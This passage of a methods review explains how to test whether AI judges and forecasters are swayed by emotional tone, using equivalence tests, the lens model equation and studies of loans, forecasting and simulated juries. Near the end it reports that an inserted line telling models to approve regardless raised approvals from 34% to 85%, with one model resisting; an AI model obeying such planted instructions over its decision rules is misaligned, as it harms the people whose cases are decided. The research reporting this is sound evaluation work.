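The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, and so does the chance of a false alarm. Four models make six pairs. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports a simulation of four equally good models. With a 5% error rate for each test, at least one pair appeared to differ 19% of the time. Dividing the 5% by the number of pairs (the Bonferroni correction) reduced this to about 4%. In real data from six models and 1,497 exam questions, the tests found differences in 5 of the 15 pairs before correction and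 3 afterwards.

An overall test of whether the models differ is a sensible first step. But the company may not need a ranking. If it only wants a model whose response to tone is small enough to ignore, it has to test each model against that standard separately.

### Showing that an effect is negligible

Suppose another forecaster's tone effect is 2 points, with an interval of −0.6 to 4.6. The interval includes zero, so the effect is not statistically significant. But the interval also includes 4 points, which may be enough to matter, so the result doesn't show that this forecaster ignores tone. A small or noisy study can easily fail to detect a large effect.

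To show that an effect is negligible, the researcher has to choose an equivalence margin before seeing the data. This is the largest effect they will treat as negligible. The company might choose 3 points in either direction, which is a fifth of the effect of unauthorised access.

The standard procedure uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an effect of −3 or lower and the other to rule out an effect of +3 or higher. If both do so at the 5% level, the researcher can call the effect negligible. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and 3. Requiring the same of the 95% interval is slightly stricter.

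The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* gives an example of how an effect can be statistically significant but negligible. Researchers want to show that a tiring task did not affect people's mood, and they treat differences of less than half a scale point as too small to matter. With 15 people in each group, the difference is −0.32 and the 90% interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so they can't rule out either zero or a meaningful effect. With 200 people per group and the same difference, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.142, so the effect is significant but smaller than the half-point threshold.

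*The Paradox of Robustness* uses a margin of 3 percentage points for changes in approval rates, and its results include several of the possible outcomes.

| Test | Effect of emotional wording (points) | 95% interval | Conclusion with a margin of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident forecaster (invented) | 8.0 | 5.4 to 10.6 | Larger than negligible |
| *The Paradox of Robustness*, main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to 1.4 | Negligible |
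| Same, immigration cases | 0.8 | 0.4 to 1.1 | Negligible, though significant |
| Same, no rule against using the story and the story placed among the facts | 2.4 | −1.1 to 5.8 | Inconclusive |

In the last result, the estimate of 2.4 is within the margin, but the interval extends to nearly twice the margin, so the paper shouldn't describe the whole result as within it. The experiment doesn't determine whether emotional stories matter without the structure that marks them as irrelevant, which was also the condition most like an ordinary inbox.

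The forecaster's overall result is clear, but its result for reports with exposed data is not. For those reports, the effect of tone is 4 points, with an interval of about 1 to 7. Tone therefore has some effect, but that effect could be above or below the margin.

A study must also be precise enough for a good judge to pass. With a standard error of 1.34, the 90% interval extends 2.2 points either side of the estimate, so a forecaster passes only if the estimate is within 0.8 points of zero. Even a forecaster whose average response to tone was zero would fail more than half the time. Raising its chance of passing to 80% would take about 50 base incidents instead of 30.

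The margin needs a justification, because almost any judge will pass if the margin is wide enough. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) defends a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale partly by arguing that human raters typically disagree by more than that. This argument is weak for a tone test, because disagreement between raters largely averages out over many cases, whereas a response to alarm shifts the scores of all alarmed reports in the same direction. It is better to base the margin on consequences, such as how many verdicts would change, and to show the result for a stricter margin too.

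### Common misreadings

- "The coefficient for alarm is 12, so alarm adds 12 points." That holds only where the other half of the interaction is 0, in reports without exposed data. Some studies, including *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026), code features as −1 and +1 instead. The forecaster's coefficient for alarm would then be 4, half the average effect, although the predictions would be identical.
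- "Tone has a significant effect on model A but not on model B, so B is more robust." If the effects are 3 and 2 points with standard errors of 1.34, the first is significant and the second is not, yet the two models may not differ at all. The researcher has to test the difference itself.
- "The judge uses four cues, because four are significant." With enough calls, even a trivial cue becomes significant, and with few calls an important one may not. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment* suggests that the livestock study, in which experts seemed to use many more cues for invented pigs than for photographed ones, might have reached a different conclusion if it had reported the sizes of the effects.
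- "A coefficient of 0.05 in a logistic model means 5 percentage points." *The Paradox of Robustness* makes this slip when it describes an interval of −0.054 to 0.048 in log-odds as ±5%. At an approval rate of 35%, the interval is only about 1.2 points either way, which supports the paper's conclusion better than its own description does.
- "The equation predicts the judge's answers almost perfectly, so the judge is good." A close fit means that the judge applies its weights consistently. A forecaster that went by tone alone would fit its equation perfectly.

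## Comparing the AI's weights with what predicts the outcome

The regression on the vignettes shows how much weight the forecaster gives each feature, but not how much it should give. Invented incidents have no outcomes, so the right weights have to be estimated from resolved cases, which are real reports whose investigations have finished.

### Estimating the world's side

Someone records which of the vignettes' features each closed report contains, and the researcher regresses the investigation's finding on those features, just as policy capturing regresses the judge's answers on them. The people coding the reports should not know how the investigations ended, since a report may seem more alarming to someone who knows that it led to confirmed harm. They should also code only what the report states, because the forecaster could not have used facts discovered later, such as exposed data that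 investigators found after a month.

Suppose a second company uses the same forecaster and has 1,600 closed cases. Investigators confirmed harm in half of them. Each feature is present in half of the reports and uncorrelated with the other features, which is much tidier than a real archive but keeps the arithmetic simple. The company runs the forecaster on all 1,600 reports, and the forecaster's weights match those from the vignettes.

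| Feature | Effect on the forecaster's estimate (points) | Effect on the rate of confirmed harm (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exposed | 30 | 40 | −10 |
| Access unauthorised | 15 | 30 | −15 |
| Uncontained after an hour | 10 | 20 | −10 |
| Alarmed wording | 8 | 0 | +8 |

The forecaster gives too little weight to all three facts and too much to alarm. The researcher can get the last column directly by subtracting each outcome (0 or 100) from the forecast and regressing this error on the features. Each coefficient is the forecaster's weight minus the world's weight, with its own margin of error. With 1,600 cases, the figure for alarm would be 8 points, give or take about 4.

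Besides being large enough, the archive has to include reports to which the forecaster gave low estimates. If the company investigated only the reports that the forecaster put at 50% or more, hardly any calm report without exposed data would be resolved, because the forecaster's estimates for those reports run from 18% to 43%. The company could not then use the archive to test whether alarm predicts harm when no data has been exposed, which is where alarm affects the forecaster's estimates most. The company can prevent this by also investigating a random sample of the reports below the threshold.

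How accurate a judge appears also depends on the criterion. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) lists the criteria used in 35 studies of human judges. Some are outcomes, such as whether a company went bankrupt or whether a psychiatric patient became violent within a week of admission. Others are opinions, such as a single physician's judgment in a study of heart failure. If the judge being tested makes the same error as that physician, the error is counted as accuracy. In one of the studies with a real outcome, three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides, and their ratings had essentially no correlation with how many months the patients survived. The same ratings might have appeared much more accurate if the criterion had been a fourth pathologist's opinion.

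### The lens model equation

Once the researcher has regressed both the judgments and the outcomes on the same cues in the same cases, the lens model equation splits achievement into its sources:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √((1 − R_e²)(1 − R_s²))

- r_a is achievement.
- R_e is predictability, the correlation between the criterion and the best weighted sum of the cues. It limits how well anyone could do by adding up these cues.
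- R_s is consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the judge's own captured policy. Random variation between calls lowers it, and so does any rule that a weighted sum can't express.
- G is matching, the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions. It is 1 if the judge's weights are proportional to the world's.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for example, the judge picks up a valid cue that the researcher never coded.

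The equation can separate the two forecasters from the first invented archive, which both had an achievement of 0.36.

| Forecaster | Matching | Predictability | Consistency | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows wording alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| Follows exposure but misreads one report in five | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

(C is zero for both.) The first forecaster applies the wrong policy perfectly, and the second applies the right policy badly.

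The first row also shows a weakness of the matching index. This forecaster puts all its weight on alarm, which adds nothing to the prediction, yet its matching is 0.60 because alarm and exposure usually occurred together in that archive. When cues are correlated, a judge can score well on matching even if its weights are quite wrong. Researchers should therefore always report the weights alongside the index.

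Karelaia and Hogarth's review provides a rough standard of comparison for people. The 2007 working paper version covers 259 task environments from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. Achievement averaged 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Median matching was higher, at 0.91, so a minority of very poor matches pulled the average down. Matching was worse with more cues, averaging 0.71 with more than three and 0.88 with two or three.

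The version that Karelaia and Hogarth published in 2008 covers a slightly different set, 249 environments from 86 papers. It appears to be the review mentioned earlier, which reported an average achievement of 0.56, so the change of sample hardly affected that figure. Both versions conclude that the most effective feedback for people learning a task was information about the task itself, such as how the cues relate to the outcome. A company could likewise tell its AI judge how strongly each cue predicts the outcome, then run the vignettes again to see whether the judge's weights had changed.

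C averaged 0.05 in the working paper, and *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) left it out because it is generally so small. A test of tone should include C because it can show that the regressions are missing a valid cue. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, C averaged 0.03 when the experimenter gave the judges the cues and 0.13 when the judges had to find the cues themselves, probably because they used information that the researchers had not coded. An AI judge reading real reports also has to find the cues itself. If its C is well above zero, the regressions lack a valid cue, and if that cue tends to occur in alarmed reports, the estimated weights for alarm are wrong in both the regression for the AI's judgments and the regression for the outcome.

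### How little accuracy shows about tone

The equation is easy to work through by hand for the second company. Correlations measure everything in standard deviations, so the weights have to be rescaled. A feature present in half the reports has a standard deviation of half the distance between absent and present, so the forecaster's weights become 15, 7.5, 5 and 4 points. The outcomes have a standard deviation of 50 points, so the world's weights become 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0. Because the cues are uncorrelated, these weights are also their ecological validities.

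Predictability = √(0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0²) = 0.539

Matching = (15 × 0.40 + 7.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.20 + 4 × 0) ÷ (√(15² + 7.5² + 5² + 4²) × 0.539) = 0.957

Consistency is about 0.90 because of the noise between calls assumed earlier and because a plain weighted sum can't capture the interaction between tone and exposure. With C at zero, achievement is 0.957 × 0.539 × 0.90 = 0.464.

If the forecaster stops giving weight to tone and nothing else changes, matching rises to 0.982 and achievement rises from 0.464 to 0.476. The forecaster had given tone half as much weight as unauthorised access, yet removing it improves accuracy by only 0.012. Nobody would notice a gain that small, because even with 1,600 resolved cases the 95% interval around 0.464 runs from about 0.42 to 0.50.

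Matching is 0.957, well above the human average, even though the forecaster underweights every fact and responds to a worthless cue. It stays high because it depends mostly on the largest weights, and the forecaster ranks the facts in the right order. A company that compared forecasters by accuracy alone could improve this one much more easily by averaging five calls for each report. Averaging would cancel most of the noise and raise achievement to about 0.50. That increase is three times as large as the one from removing tone, but the averaged forecaster would respond to alarm exactly as much as before.

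Ignoring tone can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the writers. If alarm carries some information about harm beyond the three facts, with a world weight of 0.15, the forecaster that uses tone does better than the one that ignores it. If the weight is −0.15, perhaps because people with little to report have learned to exaggerate, the forecaster that uses tone does clearly worse.

| World weight of alarm | Achievement of the forecaster that uses tone | Achievement of the forecaster that ignores tone |
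|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.494 | 0.476 |
| 0 | 0.464 | 0.476 |
| −0.15 | 0.434 | 0.476 |

The break-even point is a weight of about 0.06, where harm is confirmed 6 percentage points more often when the tone is alarmed and the facts are the same. Above that weight, relying on tone makes this forecaster more accurate, though the company may still object under a rule that only stated facts count. The last column never changes, which shows a practical advantage of ignoring tone: the forecaster's accuracy doesn't depend on how people write in a given year.

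### Shifts that correlations miss

If the forecaster added 10 points to every estimate, its achievement would still be 0.464, because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the forecasts. But many more reports would cross the company's 50% threshold and be escalated needlessly.

*Does the story you hand an AI decide its answer?*, a web page by the communication scientist Ljubisa Bojic, gives an example of such a shift. Two language models made 600 forecasts about whether 20 invented nations would collapse, reasoning either plainly or according to one of several theories of history. One approach shifted the forecasts towards collapse without changing their order much. The correlation was 0.98, but seven verdicts flipped towards collapse and none flipped the other way. The theory was part of the models' instructions, so this result concerns the effect of telling models how to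 reason, not the effect of the material's tone. Because the nations were invented, there are no real outcomes against which to check which approach was more accurate.

Researchers can check this with resolved cases. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The incident forecaster scores about 0.198. Adding 10 points to every estimate would raise its score to 0.211 but leave the correlation unchanged.

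But the forecaster's response to alarm affects the Brier score almost as little as it affects achievement. Without that response, the score would be 0.196 instead of 0.198. A simple calibration check would also look reassuring, since the average forecast is 51.5% and investigators confirmed harm in 50% of cases. To see the problem, the researcher has to separate the reports by tone. The average forecast is 47.5% for calm reports and 55.5% for alarmed ones, but the true rate is 50% for both.

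Companies often correct a badly calibrated forecaster with a formula that converts each stated probability into a better one. Such a formula can't correct the forecaster's response to tone. For example, two reports each describe an unauthorised intruder and no exposed data. In the first, which is written calmly, staff took three hours to shut the intruder out. The forecaster puts the probability of harm at 43%, but investigators confirm harm in 55% of such cases. In the second, which is written in an alarmed tone, staff shut the intruder out within 40 minutes. The forecaster gives it 45%, but the true rate is 35%. A formula whose only input is the stated probability will treat the two reports almost alike, and will probably leave them in the wrong order.

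### News coverage and prediction markets

Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, looked for the effect of slanted news on real forecasts. They collected 111 questions about the war in Ukraine from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. 65 were about whether one side would control a particular place by a given date, and 46 were about diplomacy. Four models made about 93,000 predictions of the market price up to a week ahead. The researchers gave the models a description of the market and its recent prices, and sometimes added a price chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments, separately or together.

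Three of the models had not learned the outcomes in training. Their forecasts on the territorial questions leaned towards Russian capture, relative to the market, by an average of 2.0 points with only the basic information and 3.4 points with all the English-language material. When that material raised a forecast, the increase was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. The fourth model's training data extended past the outcomes, but its increases were wrong just as often. Khandoga and colleagues conclude that the distortion comes mainly from the texts and describe it as partly a matter of framing.

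The evidence for a distortion is weaker than it looks. The study judges whether a push was wrong by the later market price, and the market itself overestimated Russian captures by 3.5 points. The study used prices because only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes", so outcomes would have provided little information. But when 62 questions end in "no", most of their prices have to fall towards zero, so an upward push will usually be wrong whatever caused it. The study tests the error rate against 50%, as if prices were equally likely to rise or fall. A fairer baseline would be the error rate of upward pushes assigned at random to the same questions and dates, which could be well above 50%. A baseline that high would also explain why a model that knew the outcomes did no better.

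Even if the news did mislead the models, the study can't show whether its wording was responsible, because the full English-language condition adds facts, maps and other people's opinions at once. The articles came overwhelmingly from Western media and included no Ukrainian-language analysis, so the selection of facts may have been lopsided too. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean in all three models, but those sources contain casualty reports and front-line maps as well as a different tone. The researchers also point out that the models' written reasoning gave Russia 2.3 to 3.7 times as many offensive verbs, but a neutral account would also use such verbs for an army that is attacking a town.

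Testing the effect of wording would need a neutral version of each article that keeps every fact, as in the archive test described earlier. The Ukraine study does provide a source of resolved cases for forecasters of public events, though it would be more useful if its questions had resolved "yes" about as often as "no".

### Source reputation

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) also compared how models weigh the source of a claim with how reliable that source is. The researchers asked 13 models factual questions with numerical answers, such as the percentage of Americans who held some opinion in a given year. They then told the model that a named news site had given a particular figure, and recorded how far the model moved from its first answer. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and in reliability, with reliability taken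 from a composite of existing ratings. The claimed figure was either correct or wrong by a factor of two or three.

Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the revision had a correlation of 0.07 with the site's popularity and 0.03 with its reliability. The models relied on popularity about twice as much as on reliability, but hardly on either. Larger and newer models (the newest was GPT-5) were better at telling helpful figures from misleading ones, but no better at telling good sources from bad. Models can still respond to the type of source. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that when pieces of information conflicted, open-weight models preferred those from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media. Models may miss the finer distinctions between one news site and another.

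One of Ashkinaze and colleagues' follow-ups separates two causes of the weak link between the models' revisions and the published reliability ratings, somewhat as the lens model equation does. The models had to rate a site's reliability before revising their answer. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the published ones. Their revisions had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.09 with the published ones. The models' ratings were therefore only moderately accurate, and their revisions only partly reflected those ratings.

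However, the experiment measures only the judge's side of the lens model, which is the weight it gives each cue. The researchers attached correct and incorrect figures to sites regardless of reliability, so in the experiment a reputable site was no more likely to be right than a disreputable one. This was the right way to separate the two cues, but it meant that the standard for judging the weights had to come from elsewhere. The researchers surveyed 299 American users of language models, who agreed that a model should revise its answer more for a reliable source. That seems sensible, but it doesn't establish how much more. Finding the right weight would require checking how often real claims from each site are true.

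### Cues that resemble the question

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, gave two language models descriptions of 14,000 people from the European Social Survey, including their country, personal values and other attributes. The models then answered 15 attitude questions as each person. The survey contained these people's real answers, so the researchers could estimate how strongly each attribute predicts what people say and how strongly it affects what the models say.

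The models relied far too heavily on the descriptions. A person's attributes accounted for 19% of the variation in the real answers. On the same scale, the variation they produced was 62% in Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 47% in GPT-5-mini's. The models also gave too little weight to country and too much to personal values, which made up about a third of the predictable part of people's answers but more than half of Gemini's and about seven tenths of GPT-5-mini's. The attribute closest in meaning to the question tended to dominate the models' answers.

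The lens model equation gives a rough idea of how much this lowered achievement. If attributes explain 19% of the variation in real answers, predictability is about 0.44. Gemini's answers had a correlation of 0.59 with the answers expected from people with the same attributes. Multiplying the two gives 0.26, close to the observed correlation of 0.28 between Gemini's answers and real people's. Gemini's answers were also very consistent, at about 0.83, which implies a matching of around 0.7. The same calculation gives about 0.64 for GPT-5-mini. Both are below the average of 0.81 for human judges, although the tasks are quite different and the figures pool 15 questions. Most of the shortfall in achievement arises because people with the same attributes disagree, and no choice of weights could remove it.

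An AI judge could easily make a similar mistake, even though judging an incident differs from imitating a survey respondent. If a forecaster is asked how likely harm is, the word "agonising" is closer in meaning to the question than the fact that a contractor had no permission to open a folder.

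## Results for decisions governed by explicit rules

Emotional words like "agonising" are less likely to sway a judge when a written rule already settles the case. Lenders, hospitals and universities make many such decisions, and the people affected often describe their troubles at length. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins tested whether these descriptions change what language models decide. On average the descriptions made almost no difference, but most of the cases were so clear that tone had little chance of changing the decision.

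### Loans, triage and grade appeals

Chun and Elkins wrote nine cases, three each about loans, emergency triage and grade appeals. In one loan case, an applicant with a credit score of 672 wants to refinance a mortgage. The lender requires a score of at least 680, so the correct decision is to refuse. One version of the file adds a vivid account of insecure housing and personal danger. Another adds neutral text of about the same length on an unrelated topic, such as a botanical garden. The positive control raises the score to 700, which should change the decision to approval. The lender's rules exclude hardship stories, so under them the story is a tone cue, even though it describes events.

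The added passages had three levels of emotional intensity and two styles, eloquent and broken fragments. With the positive controls, this made 18 versions of each case and 162 prompts in total. Chun and Elkins ran the prompts in February 2026 and repeated each condition 20 times.

| Model | First released | Shift in approvals with emotional text (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | −0.2 | −1.9 to 1.5 |
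| GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | 0.7 | −1.3 to 2.7 |
| DeepSeek V3-0324 | March 2025 | 1.1 | −0.8 to 3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | November 2025 | 1.1 | −0.5 to 2.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | April 2024 | 0.0 | −2.7 to 2.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 0.8 | −0.9 to 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 2023 | −2.6 | −4.5 to −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | April 2025 | 0.6 | −1.3 to 2.4 |
| All eight | | −0.1 | −1.7 to 1.4 |

More intense stories did not have larger effects. The shift was −0.1 points for the mildest stories, 0.6 for the middle level and −0.6 for the strongest. Decisions flipped in 2.9% of the 6,734 matched pairs, 88 towards approval and 106 away from it. Mistral-7B seems to have become stricter after reading emotional text, but it also more often failed to give a usable answer after neutral text, and those missing answers could account for the whole shift.

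The pooled shift of −0.1 does not quite match the shifts for individual models and cases. The eight models' shifts average +0.2 and the nine cases' shifts average −0.4, and weighting by the number of answers doesn't bring either average to −0.1. The flips alone imply a shift of about −0.3. Missing answers probably explain the mismatch, because they would leave slightly different mixes of cases and models in the emotional and neutral groups. All these figures are much smaller than the 3-point margin that Chun and Elkins used, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion.

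Their conclusion also holds under a stricter analysis that treats the nine cases as the sample, as one should when generalising to other cases. The 95% interval then runs from about −1.3 to 0.5, still well inside the margin.

### How much room a clear rule leaves

That interval applies only to cases like these nine, in which the rules and facts point to a single correct answer. If a story raised approvals from 50% to 62% in an evenly balanced case, the same change in log-odds would raise them only from 1% to 1.6% in a case as clear as the mortgage. The experiment shows that emotional text rarely changes the decision when the rule is clear. It can't show whether the text had no effect on the models or an effect too small to change the verdict.

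The positive controls are reassuring in only some of the cases. After a change of fact, the models gave the right verdict 82.2% of the time overall and 97% to 100% of the time in four loan and triage cases, but only 44% and 55% of the time in two of the grade appeals. In the 44% case, a student appeals 48 hours after an exam deadline without any documents. Emotional text had no effect on approvals there, but a change of evidence that should have reversed the verdict usually didn't. The lack of an emotional effect in that case is therefore weak evidence that the models were judging on the facts. Chun and Elkins think the models had trouble interpreting the rules about documents, which is plausible because the other cases depend mostly on numbers.

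The neutral text also has a flaw, though a less serious one. In one neutral sample, the person asks the official to evaluate the request strictly under the applicable rules, while in the matching emotional sample the person pleads for an exception. In the six cases where the rules go against the person asking, the call for strictness and the plea should both widen the gap between the two versions. The gap was still close to zero, which makes the result for those cases somewhat more convincing.

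Chun and Elkins also describe the models' response as roughly 100 times smaller than framing effects in people. This comparison is much weaker than the rest of the study. The human figures come from reviews of other experiments, including ones on gain and loss wording and on jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence. The study did not have people decide the nine cases, and a loan officer with a firm cut-off of 680 might also refuse nearly every applicant with 672. The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is close to zero. If the true effect were at either end of the pooled interval, it would be only 8 to 10 times smaller than the low end of the human range.

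### Variations on the test

In the main experiment, Chun and Elkins gave the models a good deal of help. They instructed the models to consider only admissible facts, used rules that made hardship stories inadmissible, and put the story in a separate, labeled block. In further experiments, they removed these aids and varied several other features of the test.

| Variation | Shift in approvals (points) | 95% interval |
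|---|---|---|
| Temperature of zero | −0.1 | −2.3 to 2.1 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | 1.0 | −2.5 to 4.6 |
| Story placed among the facts | 1.1 | −2.5 to 4.8 |
| Answers in ordinary prose | −0.8 | −4.2 to 2.8 |
| Two reasoning models from January 2025 (o3-mini and DeepSeek R1) | −1.4 | −9.3 to 6.5 |
| More persuasive stories, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 0.6 | −3.6 to 4.8 |
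| Unusual thresholds, such as a credit score of 723 | 0.2 | −7.3 to 7.7 |
| Three borderline cases | 2.3 | −2.7 to 7.1 |

Only the first interval lies within the 3-point margin. The estimates scatter around zero, so a large general effect is unlikely, but the other seven experiments were too imprecise to show that the effect is negligible. The number of models covered by the second row is also unclear, because the main text of *The Paradox of Robustness* reports answers from all eight models, but according to an appendix only three open models were included.

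Where the story appears may matter more than the rule against using it. On average, placing the story among the facts raised its effect by 2.3 points, and deleting the rule raised it by 0.9. Making both changes produced the inconclusive 2.4 points discussed earlier. Even then, the models had a credit score and a cut-off to compare it with.

The borderline cases are more interesting because their answers are less clear. Results differed across the three cases, which the average hides. In one, a loan applicant only just met every criterion, and the models approved the loan every time with either text. In another, a patient's vital signs stopped just short of the limits, and emotional text shifted the decisions by −0.6 points. In the third, a student who had finished 40% of an assignment appealed a grade under a rule that required "substantial progress". Emotional text raised approvals of the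 appeal by 8.2 points, with an interval of −1.5 to 17.9.

Approvals rose by 50 points in Llama-3-8B and 37 in Grok 4.1 Fast. These two models more than account for that increase, so approvals in the other six must have fallen slightly on average. Chun and Elkins reasonably treat the result as a lead for further research because it is the largest of many comparisons. Still, chance would not often produce a 50-point gap between two groups of about 20 answers. A company that used either model for decisions involving phrases like "substantial progress" would have good reason to run its own test.

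In a later extension to immigration law, the average also hides one model's response. The five cases depended on facts such as a sponsor's income, an asylum filing deadline and how many days a citizenship applicant had spent in the country. The pooled shift was 0.8 points, within the margin. Six of the eight models did not shift at all, and Mistral-7B shifted by −0.2 points. Llama-3-8B shifted by 6.1 points, with an interval of 3.2 to 8.7, which exceeded the margin. It also passed only 45% of the positive controls, which suggests that it was already applying the rules unreliably. Mistral-7B passed only 41%, so its small shift is weak evidence that it resists tone.

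The asylum case had the most harrowing stories, about torture and persecution, but they changed none of the models' decisions. However, Chun and Elkins had excluded rules with many waivers and exceptions, because under such rules a moving story might contain legally relevant facts. That made it easier to separate the effect of emotion from the effect of relevant facts, but it left out some of the cases in which human officials have the most discretion.

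When Chun and Elkins inserted a line telling the models to approve regardless, approvals rose from 34% to 85%. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the instruction. The other models had ignored hardship stories, but this instruction changed their decisions, so resistance to emotional wording does not imply resistance to manipulation in general.

### Sympathy for a defendant

Human judges who decided the same case provide a comparison. Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international criminal tribunal. They crossed two factors, which side a weak precedent favoured and how sympathetic the defendant was. The precedent had no detectable effect. The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, but none of their written reasons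 mentioned the defendant's characteristics. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more.

With about 16 judges per defendant, a 45-point difference is roughly seven judges, and the 95% interval runs from about 15 to 75 points. The effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), the same researchers compared 31 judges with 91 students at elite US law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent, and sympathy made little difference to their decisions.

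Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Like the students, GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent but not to sympathy. According to Tech.co's *Study*, over 90% of GPT-4o's decisions followed precedent, against 85% for the students. The response to precedent serves as a positive control, since it shows that GPT-4o was reading the file and could change its verdict.

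Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like the judges. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it explicitly to take sympathy into account. According to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary that Claude drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited, GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic factors but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant. This is a stronger result than a failure to respond when nobody has asked for sympathy. (Whether a good judge should respond is the dispute between formalists and realists described earlier.)

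But the experiment varied facts about the defendants, not tone. As Bownds (2017) notes in *Decision-making*, the two defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude. The judges may have responded to any one of these or to the combination. The differences did not affect GPT-4o's decisions, but that doesn't show how it would respond to a more moving account of the same defendant.

All the evidence also comes from one appeal, so it has the same limit as hundreds of runs of the incident forecaster on one shared folder. The appeal is based on a real case, so GPT-4o may have read about it in training. Adding judges doesn't solve the problem of relying on a single case. *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann, 2021) recruited 299 judges from seven countries and again found hardly any effect of precedent, but all of them decided the same international criminal appeal.

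Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, on a case about a car accident that injured a passenger. The experiment comes from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which 61 federal judges decided which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann varied where the accident happened, whether the sympathetic party was the plaintiff or the defendant, and whether the court sat in Wyoming or South Dakota. The court's location determined whether the judges had to apply a firm rule or a looser standard.

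GPT-5 got the law right every time in the accident case, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors. The University of Chicago Law School reports that Posner, in his April 2026 lecture, presented this as another example of the pattern in the war-crimes case. It fits that pattern only in how well GPT-5 and the judges followed the law. Klerman and Spamann found no evidence that sympathy affected the human judges either, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5 resists a bias that judges have. And since all of GPT-5's answers were correct, the case may have been too easy for sympathy to matter, as the mortgage case was.

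### Simulated jurors

Criminal juries have more discretion, and simulated juries respond to defendants' statements. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) tested 20 models, from GPT-4o Mini (2024) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 500 contested criminal cases. Each model played 12 jurors with different political views and decided every case with and without a statement from the defendant. The cases left room for disagreement, and the models were unanimous in only three of them.

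A human expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 to 15, and Wu measured how much the defendant's statement changed the severity of the verdicts. Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts became 0.55 points more lenient on average, and Qwen3's became 0.59 points harsher. The statement made the average verdict harsher in 15 of the 20 models. Some simulated jurors took remorse as an admission of guilt or found the statement inconsistent with the evidence.

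Between 14% and 32% of verdicts changed, depending on the model, but Wu did not measure how many would have changed if the models had judged the unchanged file a second time. GPT-5.5 became more lenient in 8.8% of cases and harsher in 9.0%, and these changes could be largely noise. The evidence of a real response is clearer for Gemini 3 Flash, which became more lenient in 15.0% of cases and harsher in only 5.3%.

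These statements contain factual claims as well as emotion. In one case, a woman has stabbed her partner during a fight. Her statement expresses terror and grief, but it also says that he came at her with a bottle. That claim bears directly on self-defence, and a juror would be wrong to ignore it. Comparing files with and without such a statement therefore measures the combined effect of new claims, tone and extra length.

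Wu tried to separate some of these by having a lawyer rate how emotionally powerful and how remorseful each statement was. More emotional statements led to milder verdicts in a small majority of models and harsher ones in others, including Claude Haiku 4.5. But the more emotional statements may also have contained better excuses, and the ratings can't rule that out. The match between the defendant's background and the juror's politics had a more consistent effect than emotion or remorse. This is an effect of identity, and it partly reflects the instructions, because Wu told the models to play people with those politics.

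### Victims and prestige

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 (GPT-5 Instant, GPT-5 Thinking, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) for two biases documented in people. One is the tendency to see victims as more virtuous than other people, and the other is the halo effect, in which prestige influences unrelated judgments. Liu used short vignettes, changed one detail at a time and aimed for ten valid answers to each version.

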